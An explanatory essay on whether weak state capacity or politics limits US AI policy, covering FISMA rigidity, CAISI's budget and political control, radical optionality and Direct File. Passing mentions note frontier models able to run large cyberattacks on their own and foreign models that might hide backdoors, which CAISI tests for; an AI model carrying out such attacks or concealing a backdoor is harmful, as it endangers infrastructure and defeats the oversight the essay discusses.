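# State Capacity and Implementation as the Bottleneck for AI Policy

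## What state capacity is and why laws fail in practice

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. It depends on the people the government employs, the money and systems they work with, and how far they may use their own judgment. Implementation is the work of putting a law or order into effect. Officials write detailed rules, hire staff, buy or build software, and decide individual cases. If this work goes badly, even a well-drafted law can achieve little of what the government wanted.

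Several writers on AI policy now treat weak state capacity as the main obstacle. The best known is Jennifer Pahlka, an American government reformer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a related case. They argue that AI policy fails when government lacks the people, money, systems and freedom of action to carry it out, and they want technologists to work on those things as well as on policy ideas. Critics reply that political control, incentives and the purposes of government matter more.

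The definition of state capacity above comes from Pahlka's *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). To argue that capacity has declined, she starts with laws that Congress passed despite its reputation for deadlock. It legislated on the Covid pandemic and green infrastructure, but in her view these laws achieved only part of what lawmakers intended.

Pahlka came to government from the technology industry. In an interview for McKinsey's *Delivering services to the public—digitally—with Jennifer Pahlka*, she said her nonprofit, Code for America, began when a friend on the Tucson mayor's staff asked why the people building Twitter and Facebook couldn't help with the city's problems. The nonprofit started by placing technology workers in city governments for a year. Boston had changed its school assignment policy so that more children could walk to school, and explained the change in a 14-page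 brochure in seven-point type. The Code for America team built a website that listed the schools open to a child based on the family's address. A test version took a couple of weeks. City staff said the normal purchasing process would have taken at least two years and cost $2 million. Pahlka later served as deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House and helped found the US Digital Service, a unit of technologists that the administration set up in 2014 after the troubled launch of HealthCare.gov.

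Her book *Recoding America* (2023) grew out of these jobs. It mainly argues that separating policy from implementation is "both false and self-defeating", as a reviewer for Inside Higher Ed put it. Pahlka told the radio station WBUR (2024) that leaders regard implementation as a detail for less important people. She traces this attitude back decades. In the 1990s, two members of Congress asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to take charge of digital strategy. Its deputy director declined because the work was operational and did not fit the office's policy role.

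Separating policy from implementation hurts both, because the people who write the rules never find out which ones fail in practice, and the people who do find out have no authority to change them. The two are also not fully separate. Contractors who write the software for a benefits system make policy, even if nobody asked them to, because their choices determine whether the policy succeeds.

One case from the book is the control software for a new generation of GPS satellites. The defense contractor Raytheon won the contract at $1.5 billion, and later revisions raised it to $6.2 billion, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *how deregulate govt*. Pahlka retold the story to a Senate committee in her testimony *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024). The team could not ship the software because one component broke it, and people throughout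 the hierarchy believed that Congress required that component. Congress had not required it. In the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, Congress had told OMB to issue high-level guidance on interoperability, the ability of systems to exchange data, and the component served as an example of how a project might achieve this. As officials at each lower level made the guidance more concrete, the example became a recommendation and then a binding requirement.

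Nobody removed the component, so Pahlka's belief that the software would have worked without it is untested, and the component may not explain the whole overrun. Her point about the imaginary legal duty holds either way.

### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka calls this process the "cascade of rigidity," in which flexible rules become strict as they pass down a hierarchy. Her fullest account of it concerns the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which governs how federal agencies protect their software and data.

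FISMA gives technical teams a list of about 300 "controls", or safeguards against hackers, to choose from. In principle, a competent team picks the ones that suit its project, implements them, and spends the rest of its effort testing. A public website that holds no personal data should need far fewer than a payroll system. In practice, Pahlka reports, government technologists routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch.

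Even a simple static website needs approval from people at several levels, and hardly anyone above the team has the technical knowledge to judge which controls matter. The team may persuade its direct supervisor, but the supervisor's superior then has to trust a group of strangers doing unfamiliar work, and so does the next person up, perhaps months later.

Compliance officers work alongside this chain, and they have an incentive to require every control. Suppose an officer approves a plan that leaves out controls 210 to 244, for good reasons, and hackers later break in. Colleagues will remember that the agency skimped, even if those controls had no bearing on the attack. If the officer insists on the full list and the website launches a year late, the team bears the delay and nobody blames the officer.

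Since every signer can block the plan, even modest caution at each level can make approval unlikely. In a hypothetical case where six people must sign and each independently accepts a tailored plan 80 percent of the time, the plan has about a 26 percent chance of approval (0.8⁶). A team that has seen a few such plans rejected will stop proposing them and start on the checklist instead.

Each of these people is behaving sensibly. The signer can't evaluate the plan, so they prefer the version that needs no evaluation. The officer avoids the one outcome that carries a penalty, and the team gives up a fight it would probably lose. But the full checklist can add months or years to a project, and much of that work is irrelevant to the system and leaves less time for testing. Because attackers change their methods, security depends more on continual testing and repair than on any list completed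 before launch. An agency can therefore complete all the paperwork and end up with a less secure system.

It is hard to know how much implementing every control weakens security. Pahlka relies on what technologists inside government have seen, and she doesn't compare break-ins between projects that chose their controls and projects that implemented all of them. The incentives she describes plausibly explain why projects implement the full list. The claim that security suffers as a result is a reasonable inference from the lost testing time.

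This example suggests that better drafting would not solve the problem, since FISMA already allows discretion and Pahlka calls it a fine law as written. The discretion disappears further down the bureaucracy. Rules can also harden without being read literally. When early guidance about the risks of AI began to circulate, an official running a healthcare data program told researchers that certain programs submitting data could not use "algorithms", a word that covers nearly any calculation a computer performs. Someone eventually sorted this out, but the researchers had already lost time.

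### How rules accumulate

Hardening does more harm because most old rules stay in force. Pahlka's standard example is unemployment insurance in New Jersey, where officials count 7,119 pages of active regulations. The program dates to the Social Security Act of 1935. She told the Senate committee that legislators and agencies have been adding to it for close to 90 years and have almost never removed anything.

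Two years into the pandemic, the state's labor commissioner showed the same pile of paper to a state senate committee. *New Jersey Labor Commissioner Robert Asaro-Angelo's Prepared Remarks* compares "over 7,000 pages" of unemployment rules with 77 pages for a state relief program and 437 for a federal recovery program. Asaro-Angelo blamed the federal government for the 7,000 pages and said that federal rules had changed about 30 times in those two years.

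People on unemployment benefits must answer questions every week to certify that they still qualify. In May 2020, more than 40,000 workers a week were answering them incorrectly, and eligible claimants gave a wrong answer more than two million times during the pandemic. The state's programmers wrote a process that cleared these cases automatically, but the US Department of Labor later made the state switch it off because federal policy required an agent to review each case personally. The rule blocked a working fix here, even if a commissioner facing angry legislators has an obvious motive to blame someone else.

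Pahlka saw the effect on staff when she co-chaired a task force on California's backlog of unemployment claims. One claims processor kept apologizing for being "the new guy", though he had been there 17 years. He told her colleague that the people who really knew the work had been there 25 years or more. New arrivals got an 800-page manual. The long training time matters most in a crisis. Pahlka pointed out in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era* that an unemployment program runs quietly for years and then has to handle ten or twenty times as many claims. No agency can handle such a surge by hiring if recruits need a decade or two to learn the rules.

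Pahlka also disputes the usual explanation that old computers were to blame. California's oldest software, written in the decades-old programming language COBOL, paid claims quickly. Claims stalled when they had to pass through layers that programmers had added in the 1990s and 2000s, much as the legislature had added mandates. Pahlka recalled that lawmakers gave the department even more mandates while it was struggling.

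A page count is a crude measure because some of those pages protect claimants from arbitrary refusal or the fund from fraud. Pahlka accepts that many of the regulations are important. She doesn't claim to know the right length, but she told ChinaTalk that it is certainly more than 20 pages and ought to be a lot less than 7,000.

### Mandates, constraints and enablement

When an agency performs badly, lawmakers tend to respond with mandates, which tell it what it must do, or constraints, which limit how it may do it. Pahlka thinks both usually fail to fix the problem. A mandate doesn't supply the staff or money to carry it out, and it doesn't set a priority, because the agency must still obey every earlier mandate. Constraints become more rigid as they pass through the cascade. Over time the problem reinforces itself. Congress assumes that officials are incompetent and prescribes their work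 in more detail. Officials then learn that following the process keeps them safe, and they lose the practice in judgment that would have made them competent.

Pahlka's alternative is enablement, which means asking what stops an agency from delivering, then removing the obstacle or supplying what is missing. Her example is a congressional office that asked how to force a particular agency to perform better. She replied that Congress had been sending the agency orders and rules for decades without any improvement, and suggested asking what was in its way. One obstacle turned out to be that budget processes fixed the agency's spending on each project far in advance, before anyone understood what the project needed.

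She proposed a working capital fund, which is money that an agency can hold and spend as needs arise. A team that discovers halfway through a project that its plan was wrong can then pay for a better one without waiting for the next budget. The staffers agreed. Pahlka presents this as a start, and the story ends there, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show whether it works.

Enablement is compatible with controls. Pahlka writes that government needs constraints on its use of AI and that loosening them too far would be undesirable. She compares a government that focuses on constraints and neglects enablement to a country that obsesses over car safety features but neglects to teach anyone to drive.

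Removing a rule helps when the rule is the obstacle, but in two of Pahlka's own examples it isn't. In the FISMA case, the law already lets teams choose. The office responsible for the federal student aid form that the Education Department botched in 2024 relied on rigid contracting even though, by Pahlka's account, it had the flexibility to do otherwise. Enablement therefore has to change what officials get blamed for as well as what the rules permit. Pahlka partly addresses this in her testimony by asking for people in agencies who can tell a risky use of technology from a harmless one and have the authority to act on it. She also asks Congress to hold up successes in its oversight as often as it questions failures, but both changes are much harder to legislate than a working capital fund.

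### Two meanings of AI policy

All of this concerns government's own operations. "AI policy" can mean the rules for government's own use of AI, such as whether a benefits office may use it to sort claims, or government's oversight of the companies that build AI. In the 2024 essay, Pahlka writes that she is concerned "exclusively" with use inside government. In her Senate testimony, she called constraints on AI an important conversation and left that conversation to AI safety experts.

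The Institute for Progress works mainly on oversight, particularly on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It wants the government to be able to answer questions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), such as how far Chinese developers trail American ones or whether a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor. "Readiness requires state capacity," the Institute writes of CAISI. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, also from the Institute, lists funding the center under the same phrase.

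The same vocabulary covers two different problems. Pahlka describes public servants who have too many rules to follow. An overseer of AI companies more often has too few experts, too little money, and poor access to facts that companies keep secret for competitive reasons. It may also lack power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A reader could accept everything Pahlka writes about FISMA and still want strict new laws for AI companies, because evidence that rules paralyze a federal software team isn't evidence of how rules would affect a private AI developer. Pahlka's account does apply to the overseer itself, which is a federal office and has to hire and buy things under federal rules.

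CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers and evaluates their models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models. The center is small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The Institute for Progress puts the figure at about $15 million, including a temporary loan.

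The center has had three names. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because of an executive order of September 29. The order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) already used the new name on October 12. Most writing about the center still uses the name CAISI.

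Other offices carry out US AI policy too. OMB writes the guidance on how federal agencies may use AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required every agency to have a chief AI officer, who adapts that guidance for the agency's staff. Pahlka worried in 2024 that these officers would become one more step in the cascade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, administers the export controls that companies must follow, including those on advanced chips.

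## The case for building capacity first

Pahlka and her allies want government to build capacity before it adds more rules or powers. For government's own use of AI, their main example is President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. As Pahlka reads the order and its guidance, an agency wanting to use AI had to consult outside groups, study how the tool would affect different demographic groups, and let people appeal its decisions and opt out of its use. She finds each safeguard reasonable on paper, but worries about the "cascade of rigidity", in which officials apply rules more rigidly at each level down the bureaucracy.

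### The 2023 safeguards

Pahlka takes her test case from two law professors, Daniel Ho and Nicholas Bagley. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. If the safeguards applied, people could refuse to have a machine read their mail. But the service can't tell whose envelope it is until something reads the address, so a postal worker would have to look at every envelope first. A right to appeal would also make little sense, since the remedy for a misread address is to deliver the letter again. Pahlka writes that having to switch off the machines until every requirement was met would cripple the service.

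Pahlka says only that the guidance "seems to require" this. The final version, OMB's memo of March 2024, limited the strictest safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety, and it let an agency's chief AI officer waive them. A confident official would have exempted address reading. Pahlka is predicting that many officials would lack that confidence, and the example of the official who told researchers not to use "algorithms" suggests that her fear is realistic.

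Consultation could cause the longest delay. The order pointed agencies to public hearings and to notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must consider the public's comments before making it final. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this process takes four years on average. Pahlka expects AI consultations to take even longer, because many advocacy groups oppose government AI and nervous officials would check the process extra carefully. By then the tool would be long out of date. But the four-year average is for whole regulations, and an agency with a question about one piece of software could hold a single hearing. Pahlka wants lawmakers to ask questions like whether the agency's staff would dare to do that.

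OMB's draft guidance also implied that agencies had to consider abandoning a tool if members of the public responded negatively. OMB later clarified that negative feedback would not automatically end a project. Pahlka thinks cautious officials might still treat such feedback as a veto.

The safeguards also conflict with older rules. A separate order in 2021 required agencies to plan how their programs could serve different groups more fairly. Two years later, 21 of the 25 agencies in a review that Pahlka cites reported serious problems with the data they needed. She mainly blames the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies handle personal data, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information they can collect from the public. An agency that must study how an AI tool affects each demographic group faces the same shortage of data. This evidence is stronger than the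 postal example because it doesn't depend on anyone misreading the rules.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced the guidance with a memo that kept the chief AI officers and required safeguards, including human oversight and a way to appeal, for "high-impact" uses of AI. Officials still have to decide which uses count as high-impact, so Pahlka's concern also applies to the new rules.

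### Orders that agencies did not carry out

Agencies had already struggled with simpler AI requirements. Lawrence, Cui and Ho, in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two executive orders from the first Trump administration and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They identified 45 requirements and searched public records for evidence that each had been carried out. They could confirm fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half the agencies they checked had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

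An agency can do the work without publishing it, so the true share may be higher. The count also doesn't distinguish agencies that couldn't comply from those that didn't try. Lawrence and colleagues suspect both, citing a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap." The remedy depends on the cause, since extra staff won't help much if no senior official wants the job done.

States face similar problems with fewer experts. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, argues that states are passing AI laws without the staff, expertise or money to apply them. Its main example is a 2023 California law that ordered the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that agencies used to assist or replace human judgment. The department polled agencies with two emails and reported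 that there were none.

Yet the state's unemployment office was using an algorithm to score how likely each application was to be fraudulent, and its health insurance exchange was using software to help judge eligibility. Some of Siegel Singh's other examples, such as a chatbot for student aid applicants, may fall outside the law's definition, but that is harder to argue for the fraud scores. They were public knowledge, and someone with the technical background to ask follow-up questions would probably have found them.

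### What a capable overseer would cost

Overseeing AI companies requires a government to learn about systems that belong to someone else and change every few months, whereas compiling an inventory only requires it to learn about its own software. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks the 2026 releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the US government unprepared. Both models were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Mythos.

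IFP proposes a bigger CAISI. It groups the center's tasks under the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan into four workstreams. Bringing AI experts into government would cost $3.5 million a year, developing tests and standards $24.6 million, monitoring AI progress and running the tests $13.7 million, and sharing the results with industry and other countries $10.2 million. These add up to $52 million, and support staff, computing and other costs bring the total to $84 million. A limited center costing $26 million could test new models for the most serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or industry.

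Most of the money would go on people. IFP estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employment. $52 million would pay for nearly 150 such posts. IFP then adds one support post for every six to ten technical posts, plus 10 percent for other overhead. It adds a further 10 percent of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing.

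Applied to the $52 million, those percentages give about $79 million with the larger support staff and $74 million with the smaller one, somewhat short of $84 million. IFP also writes in one place that CAISI needs "at least" $84 million and in another that the cost is "up to" that amount, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide. The computing estimate is probably the least certain part. IFP ties it to payroll, but the cost of testing depends on how many models the center tests and how long the tests run, and both could grow much faster than its staff. The Action Plan's tasks are also recommendations, so an administration could shorten the list and lower the cost.

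CAISI has much less than either estimate. IFP's figure of $15 million combines the $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 with half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, so the center's regular budget is closer to $10 million.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, though IFP gives the new figure as $27 million. Either amount would pay for the limited center. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. That would make it harder to move money to CAISI from elsewhere in NIST's research budget, which is one of IFP's fallback ideas.

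In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032. An authorization permits spending but doesn't provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

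According to the AI governance essay *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), UK AISI receives roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI. Governments of both main parties have also made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of the British institute's main performance targets. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That comparison overstates IFP's case, because a test doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger budget. The absolute difference in funding is better evidence, and it suggests that $84 million is an ordinary amount to spend on a serious testing institute.

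BIS has more money than CAISI and legal powers that CAISI lacks, but it has to police a global trade in chips. In a submission to the federal government, IFP (2025) called the bureau "chronically underfunded, understaffed" and reported that a single shipment of smuggled AI chips was worth almost double the bureau's budget for enforcing export controls. The comparison shows how much smugglers stand to gain, but not how many shipments a larger staff would catch.

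Congress may soon test that. The bureau got $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would raise that by 76 percent, to $414.2 million, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That increase is far larger than the extra $32 million the bureau sought for fiscal 2025.

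### Radical optionality

Money is only part of the problem, because institutions also take time to build. Winter and Bullock make this the basis of a strategy they call radical optionality, which means avoiding heavy AI regulation now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate later. They make four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
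- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- It will have military uses, so governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
- The institutions that can oversee it will take years to build.

The argument depends most on the last assumption. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible powers that courts will accept. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it may have to act before any of this is ready. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government could then regulate both harshly and badly, which gives opponents of regulation a reason to support building capacity first too.

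Winter and Bullock oppose detailed rules now because technology is hard to predict and laws are hard to change. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. That helps only if the agency has people who notice when the definition is out of date and superiors who let them change it. Otherwise the flexible definition could become rigid in the way Pahlka describes.

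Many of the measures favored by advocates of building capacity first would give government more information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to a federal office, and auditors would later check both. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law. Congress would establish CAISI in law and fund it, and agencies would hire more experts than they currently need. The government would also set voluntary security standards to protect AI models from theft, and Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach. Some rules could take effect only if a specified danger appeared.

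Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures, even on one with a 95 percent chance of being useless. This argument would justify nearly anything that might help, so it gives no way to choose between measures. Governments would still have to choose, because experts and lawmakers' attention stay scarce however much money there is. Building capacity first also risks letting AI cause harm in the meantime that binding rules would have prevented.

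### What it takes to block a training run

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that government should have the power to block risky training runs. In a training run, a company uses many chips, often for months, to produce a new model. Congress could grant this power in a few lines of legislation, but using it well would require an agency to do much more than CAISI can on its present budget.

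The agency would have to know about the run. A company can start one without any outward sign, so the law would need to require notice, and someone would have to decide which runs count. The Biden administration proposed a BIS rule that would have supplied some of this information. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, and the government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the 2023 order.

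Judging the danger is harder because the model doesn't exist yet. Reviewers would have to test the company's previous model and partly trained versions of the new one, then estimate how capable the finished model will be. Even ordinary testing is laborious. IFP points out that a model's best performance depends on the software around it, so evaluators have to try different setups. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check, for example, whether a faulty question caused a failure.

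If the agency decides to block the run, the company may sue. The agency then needs lawyers, a written record and a standard of danger that it set in advance. It has to confirm that the run has stopped, which probably requires access to computing records or inspectors in data centers. It also has to say what evidence would let the run resume. Throughout, it has to protect the company's secrets from foreign spies.

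Suppose five companies each propose four large training runs a year, and each review takes six people six weeks. That makes 720 person-weeks of work, or 16 full-time reviewers if each works 45 weeks a year. At IFP's price per reviewer, they would cost $5.6 million, more than half of CAISI's appropriation, before any spending on computing, lawyers or inspectors. If three companies gave notice in the same week, the agency would need 18 reviewers at once. Congress could easily afford this, but it would be harder to find that many people who can judge an unfinished frontier model.

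An agency that had regulatory power but lacked the staff to use it well could accept a company's own safety tests, in which case its review would add little. It could also block whatever it didn't understand, because its officials, like the compliance officers in the FISMA case, would be blamed for a disaster but not for a needless delay.

But capacity can't come entirely first. Reviewers learn by reviewing real runs, and companies may not show them any until the law requires it. Congress could make companies report their runs now and let the agency's power to block runs take effect a year or two later, after it has had some practice. That would fit Winter and Bullock's strategy, but it would need a new law, and the last federal attempt at a reporting rule ended after a change of president.

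## The case that politics and incentives matter more

The capacity argument assumes that a government will use the experts it hires. Critics doubt this, and CAISI's recent history supports them.

### CAISI under political control

In February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to fire up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The plan targeted workers in their probationary period, typically the first year in a federal job. Most of the center's staff were still on probation because the center was so new (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The center's director had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

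The center survived, and by 2026 many people thought it had some of the best technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. That April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly in part because it was hostile to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

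On June 2, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. That month, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

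Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said that the appointment had always been interim and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the post was still empty, with NIST's director filling in. Two former officials then told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

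Critics quoted in that ABC News story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Britain offers some support for the second view. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has influence across government without regulatory powers. But some of UK AISI's findings are public. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. If CAISI reports to the White House and publishes nothing, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it is advising the president's staff or taking orders from them.

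The administration's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable is the best evidence that expertise was not the bottleneck. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of "a war of influence" among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. With a bigger budget, CAISI might have produced a better evaluation, but it probably wouldn't have had more influence on the decision.

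One reply is that Congress can protect capacity by law. The House bill on CAISI's funding would also write the center's duties into statute, which would make the center harder for an administration to abolish. Its leaders would be more difficult to protect, because on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's 90-year-old power to shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Congress could still require the center to publish its results.

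Another reply is that political interest can return suddenly. Charlie Bullock, who helped devise radical optionality, told Transformer that a frightening incident could create a rush to strengthen CAISI. A center that had kept testing while interest was low would be useful immediately, provided it still had its experts, though some have already left.

### Direct File and the student aid form

Direct File was a free website that let people file simple federal tax returns directly with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Pahlka admired its small start. In Statecraft's *How to Actually Implement a Policy*, she recalled that when journalists asked why the IRS would serve so few people at first, she replied that Yelp had begun with San Francisco and added other cities as it improved. In *The How We Need Now*, Pahlka and Greenway (2024) listed Direct File among the "notable exceptions" to the government's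 struggle to reach its goals. They contrasted improvements in tax filing with the failed student aid form, which they blamed for a 5 percent fall in the number of 18-year-olds starting college.

The site grew from 12 states in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and the number of accepted returns rose from 140,803 to 296,531. The IRS rejected 12 percent of submissions, down from 27 percent. Despite these improvements, the Treasury suspended the site in October 2025.

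The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) gives low use and high cost as the reasons for replacing the program. Direct File handled less than 0.5 percent of all returns and cost at least $138 per return. The department preferred Free File, a partnership in which private companies offer free software to people below an income limit.

Use of Direct File was low. Fewer than 1 percent of the 32 million eligible taxpayers filed through it, compared with nearly 3 percent of those eligible for Free File. But Free File dates from 2003, and Direct File was in its second season. Media outlets had reported in February 2025 that the site no longer existed. *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that Direct File's managers blamed this confusion and a lack of outreach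 for the low use. Even so, 59 percent of the people who registered did not file through the site, some because they turned out to be ineligible.

The cost is harder to settle. The auditors put spending at $16.2 million for fiscal 2025, as of May, against a forecast of $61.2 million. The Treasury's figure of $41 million covers all returns for tax year 2024. Both the auditors and the Treasury leave out the cost of some support from elsewhere in the IRS.

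Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, interviewed more than 20 people who had worked on Direct File. His *What the death of Direct File tells us about state capacity* describes how officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, first praised the team and promised that its work would continue. They changed their position after meeting representatives of the tax preparation industry. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had lobbied hard against any government filing service. Moynihan's interviewees had a stake in the project, and the timing doesn't prove that the industry caused the decision. A lawyer for the industry's trade association did welcome it, telling Nextgov in *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) that the suspension was in taxpayers' best interests.

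Starting small, the method Pahlka favors, may have made Direct File easier to kill. The team did so to avoid a public collapse like that of HealthCare.gov, but it also meant that few voters would miss the site.

The student aid form, meanwhile, recovered. Statecraft's *When FAFSA Broke* describes how Jeremy Singer spent six months at the Education Department helping the form's 2024 launch succeed. The revised form made 1.7 million more students eligible for the largest federal grants. Students can't get federal aid without the form, so politicians of both parties needed it to work, whereas Direct File competed with a profitable industry. Moynihan concludes that political commitment can build capacity against private opposition, but that the capacity remains vulnerable without broad political support.

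### DOGE and Pahlka's concession

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk in early 2025, had the president's backing and little patience for procedure, which gave it much of the freedom of action that capacity reformers say government lacks. It helped reduce the IRS's ability to deliver. More than 28,000 employees, over a quarter of the agency, left or lost their jobs, and the IRS cut about 40 percent of its technology staff. Most of the Direct File team, like CAISI's staff in 2025, were new hires on probation, and they expected to be fired. A former employee told Moynihan that the DOGE official who ended Direct File was surprised to see people quitting and asked who was going to do the work.

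In March 2025, Pahlka herself said in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* that changing how Congress and agencies operate would take "a fair amount of disruption", though she added that she was speaking generally, about the time before Trump's inauguration. She later told ChinaTalk that civil service reform must not bring massive turnover with every new administration or "a culture of fear". She wants to disrupt rules while keeping capable people, which is a coherent position, but reformers who call for disruption don't get to choose who carries it out.

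In the same interview, Pahlka conceded much of the critics' case. AI could rewrite New Jersey's unemployment rules, she said, but it couldn't get the new version passed: "the binding constraint isn't the AI. It's our political system." She used to believe people would abandon a bad rule once someone showed how foolish it was. She now thinks every such rule has a constituency, often people whose business depends on it. Legislators also write detailed procedures because they can agree on rules when they can't agree on goals. One legislator may want a health program to keep people out of emergency rooms, while another wants it to cut costs.

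Some bad service is deliberate. Pahlka thinks, for example, that politicians designed the work requirements for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, to make the system work poorly. She said voters will have to reject them.

She replies to the critics that weak capacity also damages politics. Policies take so long to reach people that voters react to decisions made two administrations ago. If government delivered faster, voters could reward or punish the right politicians. This is plausible, but it depends on enough voters noticing the improvement, and Direct File handled fewer than 300,000 returns in its best year.

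### Better decisions or better justifications

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) argues that more staff and better tools won't improve decisions if officials have no reason to make better ones. Nicholas Caputo, a scholar of AI governance, thinks AI could help agencies reason better and make them easier to oversee. Broughel objects that Caputo describes what agencies can produce but ignores what the people in them want.

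The main example is public comment on draft regulations. A detailed comment used to require expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time, so an agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably something worth saying. AI makes an expert-sounding comment almost free to produce. An agency that can't tell which comments are informed may discount all of them, and informed people will then stop writing. Economists call this a market for "lemons", after the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognize a good car won't pay enough to persuade anyone to sell one. Fake comments were already a problem before chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fabricated.

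Agencies can misuse the same tools. Officials who have already made a decision can have AI write a longer and more polished justification for it. Broughel argues that an agency's published reasoning may not be the reasoning it used.

Caputo accepts that agencies need better incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary, but expects AI to help supply the incentives. Congress, courts and the public could use it to check agencies' work directly. Under Caputo's proposal, an agency would keep a file on the purpose, tests and versions of each AI system it used. A big enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new public process. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

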